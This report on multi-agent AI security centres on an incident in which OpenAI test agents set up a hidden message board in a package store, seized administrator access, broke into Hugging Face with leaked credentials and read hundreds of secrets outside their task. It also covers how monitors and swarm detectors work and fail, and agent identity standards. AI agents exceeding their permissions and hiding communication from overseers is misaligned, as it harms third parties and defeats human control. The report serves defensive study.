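A scan before installation can't catch later changes to a skill or to the outside pages it refers to. Operators would have to treat those pages as part of the skill, and check the skill again whenever any part of it changes.

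### Whether some arrangements are safer

Operators can also choose how to connect their agents. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, published in April 2026, compared 13 arrangements. The attacker in this study is a malicious user making a harmful request, not a hijacked agent, so the results apply only indirectly to infection. Still, a hijacked coordinator could give its workers narrow instructions like those in the study.

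The study used 100 harmful tasks in a web browser, 160 requests for harmful code and 44 harmful tasks on a desktop computer. It kept the tasks the same but varied how the agents divided the work, who could communicate with whom, and what each agent could see. In a star arrangement, a coordinator gives orders to workers that don't communicate with one another. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next in a fixed order. In a mesh, agents hand work to one another without a coordinator.

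The table gives the share of harmful tasks that the agents completed when they ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the study's main model.

| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator and one worker, given a general goal | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Coordinator and one worker, given a detailed plan | 5.0% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator and one worker, given one step at a time | 3.0% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
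| Star with 2 specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Star with 3 specialists | 27.0% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Star with 4 specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| The same star, agents see their own past reasoning | 32.0% | 21.2% | 13.6% |
| The same star, shared memory | 33.0% | 23.8% | 9.1% |
| Chain of 4 specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of 4 specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |
| The same mesh, agents see their own past reasoning | 11.0% | 19.4% | 15.9% |
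| The same mesh, shared memory | 8.0% | 15.0% | 18.2% |

No arrangement was safest in every setting. Specialists were risky in the browser, where each one controlled a single kind of action, such as clicking or filling in forms, and couldn't see the whole goal. Every agent in the mesh could see the whole goal, which may be why the agents there refused more often. The chain did worst on code. It moved from design to coding, review and testing, as ordinary engineering does, so a harmful request may have looked like an approved specification by the time it reached the later agents.

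Among the teams, a coordinator with one worker and a general goal did best overall. It completed fewer harmful tasks than a single agent in the browser and on the desktop, and the fewest of any team on code. But this doesn't hold for all models. With Qwen3-VL, the same arrangement raised the share of harmful tasks completed in the browser from 9 to 21 percent. The desktop results are also uncertain, because the gap between 4.5 and 18.2 percent is only two tasks versus eight.

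The choice of model mattered more than how the agents were arranged. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 percent of the harmful browser tasks and about 1 percent of the code requests in any arrangement, while Llama 70B completed 26 to 45 percent of the browser tasks. However, GPT-5.4 completed 15.9 percent of the desktop tasks in some arrangements, compared with 11.4 percent when it worked alone.

An operator who tests only how well a team does its job could pick a dangerous design. On browser tasks, the stars of specialists completed 95 to 98 percent of the ordinary ones, slightly more than the single agent's 93 percent, but they also completed about three to four times as many harmful ones as the single agent did. A design can be both useful and safer than these. The mesh with shared memory completed 98 percent of ordinary browser tasks and only 8 percent of harmful ones.

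### What defences cost

Making agents more suspicious of one another slows the spread of malicious instructions, but it can also make them cooperate less well. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated teams in which an attacker had compromised one agent and used it to corrupt the rest, with malicious instructions spreading through several agents in turn. The researchers tested general safety instructions and "vaccines", which were false memories of having received a malicious instruction and handled it safely. Both defences reduced the spread but tended to weaken cooperation.

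Even a low error rate can disrupt a long job. If agents wrongly reject 1 percent of legitimate messages, a job that takes 50 messages has about a 40 percent chance of at least one wrong rejection. The job then stalls unless someone notices the problem and fixes it.

Reducing contact between agents may hurt their performance less than expected. *The Interaction Tax* found that when agents read each other's work on open-ended tasks, the first round of interaction made their solutions worse 57 percent of the time, because they all settled on one answer too early. But on tasks with clear rules, criticism from other agents raised the success rate from 0 to between 47 and 73 percent. An operator could therefore keep agents apart while they look for ideas and connect them when they have something specific to check, which would also give an infection fewer chances to spread.

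### Failure without infection

Agents that don't communicate with each other can also fail together if they depend on the same model or cloud provider. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined 15 academic designs for AI trading systems and found that 12 ran on models from the GPT-4 family. If those models misread a piece of news, most of the systems might sell the same shares at once. An attacker who found a prompt that fooled one system could probably use it on the others.

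Using several models helps, but less than one might hope. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a study that found correlated errors across more than 350 models. *The Interaction Tax* found that agents built on different models can also lose the benefit of their differences once they read one another's answers.

A breakdown at a shared supplier can disable a system and its backup together. Suppose a company's main model is unavailable 0.1 percent of the time, or about nine hours a year, and the company pays for a backup that is equally reliable. If the two fail independently, they will both be down at the same time for about 30 seconds a year. If both run in the same data centre and its failures cause all the downtime, they will both be down for about nine hours.

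Switching to a backup can also cause trouble. Thousands of agents that lose a service at once may all turn to the same replacement and overload it, particularly if they run on the same model and reason alike. Companies can reduce this risk by assigning different backups to different agents in advance. To do so, they need to know what each service runs on, because agents bought from different firms may use the same model in the same data centre.

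## Monitoring many agents at once

OpenAI had signs of trouble more than six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May 2026 one of its teams saw an agent using the message board in the package store, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's security tools then raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. Staff investigated every alert, but the attack still went ahead.

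### The warnings of May to July

The 27 June alert was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many connection points on a network to see which respond. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and correctly worked out that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of the store the day before.

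The alert on 5 July followed the outage of the package store the night before. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence of a takeover. They shut the store down, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. But the response leaders did not realise how much the agents had been communicating, even though the on-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier. Testing resumed on 7 July.

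OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a different attack by agents, this time on OpenAI's own research systems, triggered the alert that finally exposed them. A security tool had detected unusual activity by accounts linked to the package store. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of a machine that ran the store and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for the security tool's sensors.

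On 20 July, the stolen Hugging Face credentials turned up among the agents' files, which connected the two cases. Hugging Face's records also contained the address of OpenAI's package store and an outside storage account the agents had used.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Jeff Brown, an expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Exposes a Blind Spot in Agent Monitoring* (2026), called the case "a failure of monitoring, attribution, and disclosure". The disclosure charge seems the weakest, since OpenAI went public the day after it made the connection. The June alert also points to a failure of judgement, which more sensors would not have fixed. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

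### What a monitor can watch

Agents leave several kinds of record, and different people can see each of them.

| Record | Who can usually see it | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | The operator, the cloud provider and the service at the other end | Which machines exchange data, when and how much | Rarely reveals the purpose |
| Tool calls | The operator and the company running the model | Each command, file or web page the agent requests | A single call may look harmless |
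| Chain of thought | The company running the model, and others if it shares the text | The agent's stated reasons | May not reflect the real cause |
| Messages between agents | Whoever runs the channel | Who assigns work and which discoveries spread | Agents may use a channel nobody knows about |

The same action can look very different in an agent's chain of thought and in network traffic. During the July attack, one agent wrote in its chain of thought, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Someone watching only the network might have seen the package store exchanging data with a popular website.

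OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors did far worse when they saw only a model's actions and final outputs than when they could read its reasoning. Monitoring also worked better when models reasoned for longer, which is encouraging for long-running agents. However, the study found most leading models to be only "fairly monitorable".

Reading so much text takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that works in stages to limit this. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to read the available reasoning, the tool calls and the sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.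 At that rate, monitoring the $15 million Navier–Stokes effort would have added about $3 million.

The total cost of monitoring depends on how much of its work a company monitors. OpenAI has not disclosed that share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI requires monitoring of all training and evaluation that involves tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more advanced Astra models, it requires monitoring of every use that involves tools.

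Checking only risky tool calls takes less computation than checking every call. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an "auto-review" mode in which another model examines any action that needs extra permissions. The reviewer can block the action before it happens or ask the user to confirm it, but this interrupts people's work.

Agents can evade monitors. *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that METR found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system.

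### Whether OpenAI's usual monitoring would have caught the attack

OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on the July tests. It had mainly used them on staff coding agents and major training runs, which it considered riskier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The technical report adds that the safeguards on customers' versions would also have flagged the activity as unsafe.

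The claim about the current monitor is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this claim after studying the attack in detail and using what it learned to make its monitoring better at finding the same kinds of behaviour. The current monitor should therefore recognise the July attack, but it might miss a different one. A fairer test would use the monitor as it stood in early July, or try the current one on unrelated incidents. Either test would also need to count false alarms on ordinary runs.

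The evidence about customer safeguards has other gaps. OpenAI says its filters for dangerous hacking would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym, but ExploitGym is a hacking test, so the filters would probably have flagged well-behaved agents too. In preliminary experiments, auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested it on. Those runs came from the incident, so they show little about how often auto-review would interrupt harmless work.

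In another preliminary experiment, OpenAI gave agents the same instructions and surrounding software as the versions customers use. The agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. This is the most promising of the results, although it concerns prevention rather than monitoring.

Even a perfectly timed alert might not have stopped the attack. On 27 June the security tool worked and staff understood much of what it had found, but the run continued because they wanted a good reason to stop it. OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This change may matter as much as the new monitor.

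### How a service can detect a group of visitors

Hugging Face could not read the agents' reasoning, and most victims of a swarm won't be able to either. They will see only the requests that reach their systems. In *SwarmReconGuard*, Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya (2026) tested whether a service can detect a swarm from those requests alone.

They studied reconnaissance, in which an attacker explores a service to learn how it works. One visitor sending 30,000 requests would be conspicuous, but 10,000 visitors sending three each would look ordinary individually and together learn just as much.

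The detector receives the time of each request, the account that sent it, the kind of information requested, and the status and size of the reply. It does not receive prompts, chains of thought or messages between the visitors. It processes requests in batches, usually of up to 64.

**Features.** For each batch, the simplest detector calculates six numbers:

- how many of the requested items are new (*N*)
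- how widely they spread over the available items (*S*)
- how regular the gaps between them are (*G*)
- how many requests seek diagnostic information (*D*)
- how varied the types of request are (*H*)
- how much of the service the visitors have covered (*C*)

It combines them into one score:

*R* = 0.18*N* + 0.22*S* + 0.20*G* + 0.15*D* + 0.15*H* + 0.10*C*

Ordinary visitors often look at the same popular items, while a group dividing up a search may cover all the items more evenly. A high score therefore suggests an organised search.

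**Decision rules.** A second detector learns what ordinary traffic and known attacks look like. For a batch with features *x*, its score is

Λ = log *p*(*x* | attack) − log *p*(*x* | ordinary)

This is positive when the batch looks more like a known attack than like ordinary traffic. A third detector keeps a running total of similar scores, adjusted for how busy the service is:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + Λₜ)

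Suppose five batches score −2, 1, 1, −0.5 and 2. The running total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't cancel out later evidence. After each batch, the total is 0, 1, 2, 1.5 and 3.5. If the alarm level is 3, the fifth batch sets off the alarm, although no batch scored above 2.

To set the alarm levels, Tavakkoli and colleagues ran every detector on 299 streams of harmless traffic and recorded its highest score on each. They set each detector's alarm level at the third-highest of its 299 scores, aiming for false alarms on about 1 percent of harmless streams.

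**Test data.** The researchers built an imitation of a city government's online service and simulated groups of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 visitors. They made 440 test runs with about 3.7 million requests. 160 runs were harmless, including some deliberately hard to classify, such as bulk downloads. The other 280 were attacks. The detectors had seen only two of the seven attack patterns in training.

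| Detector | Known attacks detected | New attacks detected | All attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 93.75% | 7.5% | 32.1% | 0.625% |
| Comparison with known attacks | 100% | 3.0% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Running total | 75.0% | 20.5% | 36.1% | 1.25% |
| Running total of combined evidence | 48.75% | 21.5% | 29.3% | 0.625% |

The detector that caught every known attack caught only 6 of the 200 new ones. Keeping a running total helped detect new attacks, but about four in five still went undetected. The false-alarm figures are based on only one or two errors in 160 harmless runs. Even if there had been no errors, the true rate could be nearly 2 percent.

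Larger groups were sometimes easier to detect. The running total of combined evidence detected no attacks by groups of 10 or 100 visitors, but it detected 31.4 percent of attacks by groups of 1,000 and 85.7 percent by groups of 10,000. The simpler running total did not improve steadily with group size, so a company can't assume that a bigger swarm will always be easier to detect.

The method is cheap. At the largest scale, the detector took about 61 microseconds per request, or about a minute for a million requests.

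The study used simulated traffic in which visitors followed scripts, so it doesn't show how well the detectors would catch AI agents that adapt. It also covers only one service, whose harmless visitors may behave differently from real customers. The laboratory gave the detectors each run's start and end times, whereas a real service receives traffic continuously, which gives a detector many more chances to raise a false alarm.

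Better features would not remove every limit. If attacks and ordinary traffic are equally common, the best possible accuracy is

½ × (1 + *d*)

where *d* measures how different the two look to the service, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). When *d* is 0, no detector can do better than a coin toss. Sun and colleagues found a similar limit for AI companies that can't tell which accounts are working together. A service in this position has to learn more about its visitors or reveal less to them.

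### Messages as a changing graph

An operator that can see messages between its agents can also draw a graph in which each agent is a point and each message is a line between two points, and track how the graph changes. An agent that suddenly starts giving orders to hundreds of others would stand out, as would two separate teams that begin to communicate.

The July message board would have produced a striking graph, but detecting it would not have required sophisticated analysis. OpenAI meant these agents to work alone, so a single message between them should have raised an alarm. The difficulty was knowing to look for messages in the package store.

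Graphs are harder to interpret when agents have permission to communicate. A healthy team with a coordinator also has one agent giving orders to many others, and the pattern changes whenever the team gets a new job. The operator would need to know what normal work looks like before it could recognise a dangerous change.

SwarmReconGuard includes a graph too, but it links visitors to the parts of the service they explore, because the service can't see their messages. When the researchers combined this graph with two other kinds of evidence, the detector caught 8.2 percent of attacks and raised no false alarms in 160 harmless runs. Without the graph, it caught 28.9 percent and raised one false alarm. Tavakkoli and colleagues conclude that their graph features need more work. Their result shows that adding a graph can make a detector miss more attacks, but they didn't test graphs of messages.

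NARCBench tests methods that look for signs of secret cooperation in models' internal activity. Those methods did markedly worse in situations structured differently from the ones they had learned from. Difficulty detecting unfamiliar behaviour therefore seems common, even among monitors that see far more than web requests.

### How quickly a company has to act

The agents went from one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, so a security team that reviewed its logs once a day could have missed the entire escalation.

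Some important steps took much less time. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a Hugging Face server first exposed private configuration data to an agent. By 05:04, live credentials were on the message board, where any other agent could use them.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a problem, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. On 11 July, the busiest day of the attack, the agents averaged about 320 recorded actions an hour. An hour's delay would have been much better than what happened, but it would still have given the agents time to steal and share those credentials.

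This is the main argument for automatic halts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to release. One safeguard automatically stops a training job if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI also reported it can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. At the average pace of 11 July, agents would take about three actions in that time.

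凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Control Room, the system behind this. When a monitor decides that a job should stop, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay of up to 35 seconds, which arises because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions.

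OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that model output also stops if the safety system goes down. This prevents agents from running unsupervised, but one fault could interrupt a lot of legitimate research. The same design would be riskier for agents that run a hospital's appointments or a power company's equipment, where a sudden stop could cause harm.

The 35 seconds cover only the time after a person or monitor orders a halt. A fast halt would not have helped on 27 June, because nobody ordered one. A halt also has to reach enough of the swarm. The July attack continued even after its main coordinators stopped. OpenAI has been developing tools to stop all agents of a certain type, or all those working on a certain test, at once.

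Stopping the model doesn't undo what its agents have done. Stolen credentials still work, and programs left on other companies' computers may keep running. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas used for the message board. Other agents had used key material left by the July attackers only a day earlier, so the cleanup was as necessary as stopping the model.

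### The privacy objection

Monitors work best when they can read everything, but agents' records contain whatever people have given the agents, such as emails, medical questions and company secrets. The records may also contain messages from people who have never used the agents and did not agree to any monitoring.

One OpenAI research project shows the trade-off. The company used AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the model had behaved badly, but only where users' settings allowed it to use their data to improve its models. That limit is reasonable for research, but if security monitoring followed the same rule, an attacker could avoid being monitored by changing a setting.

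A company can reduce the intrusion by letting staff read only the records an automated monitor flags and by deleting the rest quickly. People may still object to a machine reading their private messages, especially if false alarms regularly expose innocent conversations to staff.

Tavakkoli and colleagues cite another approach, ALTEDA, which detects threats from groups of agents using application, network and system logs, without reading prompts or replies. This keeps the content private, but logs can still reveal a lot, such as how often an employee contacts a doctor or a trade union. It also means monitors can't use the agents' chain of thought, which OpenAI found very useful.

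The privacy objection is much weaker for internal tests. The agents in July were working on a benchmark, not serving customers, so privacy was not a good reason to leave their reasoning unread. Companies could monitor such tests fully while they argue about how much to monitor elsewhere.

### When a swarm spans several companies

No company saw the whole July attack. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, Hugging Face had records of the break-in, and the agents had used services run by other companies. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July, but they did not connect their cases until they compared credentials three days later.

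A criminal swarm could be even harder to detect, because its agents might run on models from several companies. Suppose a monitor's score for ordinary traffic averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm level is 3. A company that saw every request from a certain swarm would get an average score of 4 and detect the swarm 84 percent of the time.

Now suppose the swarm divides its requests equally among five companies. If each request adds a little independent evidence, the score grows with the square root of the number of requests. Each company's score therefore averages 4 / √5 ≈ 1.8, and its chance of detecting the swarm falls to about 11 percent. The chance that at least one of the five raises an alarm is about 45 percent, and any company that does sees only a fifth of the activity.

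The companies could recover the lost evidence without sharing any conversations by adding their five scores and dividing by √5. The result would again average 4. But real traffic is less tidy than this example, and the companies would have to know which scores to combine. They might, for instance, add up the scores for suspicious activity directed at one target. Competitors may also be reluctant to reveal how much suspicious activity they see.

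Sharing specific clues is simpler. Hugging Face knew which credentials the intruder had stolen, and OpenAI's systems held copies of some of them. If Hugging Face had circulated coded fingerprints of those credentials when it announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI could have searched for matches without either company revealing a password. The companies might then have connected the two cases up to four days sooner, and before the agents broke into OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July.

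## Identity, authentication and permissions for agents

In July, Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had broken into its systems, but not whose agents they were. OpenAI had a related problem, because many of its agents used the package store under one shared credential. Better identification would have helped both companies, but it does much less to stop an agent that has permission to do something harmful.

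### Four separate questions

When an agent asks a computer system to do something, the system's owner may need to know four things:

- Which agent is this? Checking the answer is called authentication.
- Who is responsible for it? This could be the operator, the person who set the task or the company that built the agent.
- What may it do? Granting and checking permission is called authorisation.
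- Did it do this? Answering this later takes a reliable record of each agent's actions.

Identifying an agent, deciding whether to allow its request and finding out who authorized it are separate problems. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software sent a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. An agent can also prove that it has permission without revealing who gave it.

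Even the question "which agent?" is ambiguous, because a thousand copies of one coding agent are a single piece of software but a thousand running instances, each with its own task. If one instance starts a helper, a service may need to identify the helper too. Flanagan reports that this distinction between software and instance came up at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, because existing systems have not always been precise about it.

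### What a shared credential hides

If 1,000 agents share one credential for a package store and their account uploads a strange file, any of them could have done it. The company knows that it is responsible for all of them, but the store's log doesn't show which team or test the agent belonged to. The account also has to allow everything that any of its users needs, so if one agent must upload files, all 1,000 can.

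Proving which agent uploaded the file requires other evidence. Wijk and colleagues had to search agents' transcripts to trace messages on the July board, and they didn't always succeed. Staff also have reason to hesitate before cancelling a shared credential, because that would interrupt 999 agents doing ordinary work.

The agents on the message board ran into the same problem, which is why they began signing their messages.

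NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, calls credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credential and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The post also warns that people commonly share their passwords with agents, so a website may not be able to tell the customer from the agent.

If each agent had had its own credentials, OpenAI could have seen which ones were leaving notes in the package store. Allowing most agents to fetch packages but not upload anything would also have closed the route they used for their first notes in May. But neither change would have fixed the software flaw that later gave agents administrator control.

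### One booking from start to finish

A safer arrangement gives each agent its own identity and a separate token for each job. A token here is data that a computer system accepts as proof of permission. The example below combines existing standards with newer proposals, and few companies have all of it in place.

Ines wants an agent to book her a work trip to Oslo for no more than €900. Her employer runs a token server, a service that issues and tracks tokens.

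1. Ines signs in to the token server and approves the trip. The server gives her planning agent a trip token.
2. The planning agent books a flight for €480. It wants a second agent to find a hotel, so it shows the server its trip token and asks for a narrower one.
3. The server checks that the new permission fits inside the old one, then issues a hotel token to the hotel agent.
4. The hotel agent finds a room for €280. It sends the hotel's website a booking request with the hotel token, and signs the request with a private key that only it holds.
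5. The website checks the token and the signature, books the room and records both.

| | Trip token | Hotel token |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of | Ines | Ines |
| Agent that may use it | Planning agent | Hotel agent, working for the planning agent |
| Permission | Book flights and a hotel for 12–14 May | Book one room in Oslo for the same dates |
| Spending limit | €900 | €300 |
| Where it works | Approved airlines and hotels | One hotel's website |
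| Lifetime | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |

The server lets the hotel token allow only actions that the trip token also allows, so the planning agent can't pass on permissions it doesn't have. The planning agent also doesn't share the trip token, so the hotel agent never has permission to buy flights.

The token's €300 limit protects Ines even if the hotel agent behaves badly. If someone planted text on a web page telling the agent to book a €450 suite, the booking website would reject the request. The agent could still book an awful room for €280, because the token doesn't restrict quality.

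Suppose Ines cancels the trip. The server can revoke the trip token and every token that came from it, but a hotel website that checks only the signature and expiry time would keep accepting the hotel token for up to ten minutes. Checking with the server before every booking closes that gap, but then nobody can book anything while the server is down. Revoking a token also doesn't cancel a room the agent has already booked.

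### What the existing standards lack

OAuth is the standard that lets you give one app access to your calendar in another. An extension called token exchange handles the third step above, in which the server swaps one token for another. The new token can list the agent now acting, the person it acts for and the agents that passed the job along.

However, token exchange doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, so whoever runs the server has to add that rule. The standard also requires services to consider only the current agent when deciding on access, and to treat earlier agents in the chain as background information. The hotel's website could therefore see that an untrustworthy agent had passed on the job, but the standard doesn't allow it to refuse the booking for that reason.

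NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, drawing on a post by the software company WorkOS, describes delegation through several agents as the hard problem that remains unresolved. OAuth can handle one step of delegation, but context and accountability get lost when agent A passes work to B and B passes it to C. NIST points to two newer specifications that would help. Rich Authorization Requests can express detailed limits, such as the €300 cap, and Transaction Tokens aim to carry the original permission along the chain and narrow it at each step.

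Workload identity gives a running program its own credential. SPIFFE, a widely used framework, checks where and how a program is running and then issues it a cryptographic credential, usually short-lived, so developers no longer need to leave a permanent password in a file. A related project, WIMSE, is extending the idea to programs that work across several systems.

The drawback of workload identity for agents is that it identifies the program but not the job. One program might run agents for 500 employees, all under the same identity. An agent that reads a planted instruction also keeps its credential, because the program is still the same.

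Signed web requests help a website recognise agents that have no account with it. The agent signs each request with a private key, and the website uses the matching public key to check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it. The website also needs a trustworthy list of which keys belong to which companies. Without a signature, websites often have to rely on the name a program gives, which anybody can copy. But a signature doesn't show whom the agent is working for or what that person allowed.

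### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026 NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity*, the initiative focuses on verifying agents' identities so that organisations know which agents to trust, what those agents may do and how to trace their actions.

The same month, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed a project to test existing standards on agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out the plan in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and asked for comments. Many of their questions are basic, such as how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to keep tamper-proof records.

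The project would cover agents that a company runs on its own systems and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. It could therefore help a company in OpenAI's position, but not one in Hugging Face's, which had to deal with a stranger's agents.

Progress has been slow. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk in November, reported that the proposal had drawn more than 600 formal responses and described the project as planned. In mid-November the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still called it "potential" and invited comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.) The centre had published a summary of the responses, but the practical guide it hopes to produce was still some way off.

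In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Jadhav's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (2026) explains that they cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. The guidelines apply to tokens in general, so they would improve the Oslo booking but don't settle how agents should delegate. In October, NIST followed its August blog post with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

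The government also needs a system for identifying its own agents. In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa called for digital IDs for agents and said federal agencies had no unified way to establish an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Replies to the request for information

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of NIST, asked the public in January 2026 for information on agent security in general. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, sent one of the more detailed replies, *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*. They argue that organisations have to trust an agent's judgement as well as its code, because an agent chooses its own actions.

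One proposal would have CAISI study how groups of agents behave at speed and scale, including how one failure might set off others. CAISI would also help develop open standards for agent identity and a shared list of warning signs, so that companies look for the same things.

They also suggest a voluntary minimum period, such as 30 days, for keeping basic records of what agents do. The July case suggests that 30 days is too short. OpenAI's agents left their first known note on 12 May, 68 days before the alert that exposed them, so a company that deleted its records after 30 days would have lost the early evidence.

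The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told the government that identity systems can't yet give people and agents the fine-grained control they expect. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, industry coalitions recommend that policy stay flexible and adapt as evidence comes in, and that organisations assess their own agents and test them against attacks.

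Commenters on the NCCoE's separate paper on identity suggested more specific designs. SpruceID, a digital identity company, asked NIST to compare OAuth with systems in which the credential itself sets out the agent's permissions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) proposes tying an agent's permissions to a purpose that a person has declared.

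Declared purposes are appealing because they come closer to what the person wants. They are easy to enforce when software can turn them into fixed limits, as with Ines's dates and budget. A purpose such as "sort out my inbox" is much harder to enforce, because something has to decide whether each action serves it. If another AI model makes that decision, it can be fooled too.

### IDs tied to a responsible party

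Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different companies communicate securely, but Hayum and colleagues note that it does not verify who built an agent, which model it uses or what program surrounds the model.

They propose a cryptographic ID that would supply this information, much as a certificate lets a web browser check that it has reached the right website. Somebody trustworthy has to vouch for the details, and who can do so depends on where the agent runs:

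| How the agent runs | Who could vouch for it | What they could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's program calls a company's private model | The model's developer | The model, but not the customer's program or tools |
| The whole agent runs on the developer's platform | The developer | The model and much of the program around it |
| A freely downloadable model runs on a cloud service | The cloud provider | The model, and the program if it runs there too |
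| A freely downloadable model runs on the operator's own computers | Nobody, with current technology | Nothing reliable |

Hayum and colleagues say most commercial agents fall into the first three groups, and they think services may decline to deal with the rest.

Knowing who developed an agent helps a service judge how well it is likely to resist attack. After a break-in, though, the victim mainly wants to know who ran the agent. An ID meant for settling liability should therefore name the operator, or at least make the operator traceable.

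McConvey (2026) reports in *Agents are going rogue* that several organisations are working on this link, including GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, and FIDO, an industry group that develops login standards. NIST says FIDO's work on binding an agent's credential to its user is still at an early stage.

### Whether IDs should be compulsory

The best argument for requiring agents to be identified is that careless operators would stay out of a voluntary scheme. If an agent wrecks a company's database, the company needs somebody to hold responsible, and Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents that do anything consequential. A common rule would also make it easier for a business to turn away unidentified agents, since its competitors would have to do the same.

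Opponents of a rule requiring agents to identify themselves can argue that criminals would ignore it, and that the agents hardest to verify are the ones criminals can run on their own computers. The rule might still help if websites could spot unidentified agents, but these agents can pose as human visitors. To catch them all, a website would have to identify people as well.

That would be a serious loss of privacy, and even giving IDs only to agents carries some of the same risk. An agent's requests can reveal why someone is doing something as well as what they are doing. In Flanagan's example, a person asks for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the agent used the same ID everywhere, companies could combine what they know about its user.

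A better design would give the agent a different code for each service. The organisation that issued the codes would know whose agent it was and would reveal this only when the law required it. People would then have to trust the issuer, but not every website their agent visited.

R Street Institute's *The Rise of AI Agents* favours voluntary guidelines tailored to each sector, and Hayum and colleagues call for open standards for IDs rather than a legal requirement for agents to carry them. The case for requiring IDs is strongest where an agent moves money or changes somebody else's systems. Looking up the price of a flight does little harm, so requiring an ID for it would reduce privacy with almost no benefit.

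### Valid credentials, harmful actions

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that an ID can show a website who is visiting but not whether to let them in. Every agent in the July attack could have carried a valid ID and still uploaded a malicious dataset. Hugging Face would have known sooner whom to contact, which might have shortened the attack, but the flaw in its server would still have been exploitable.

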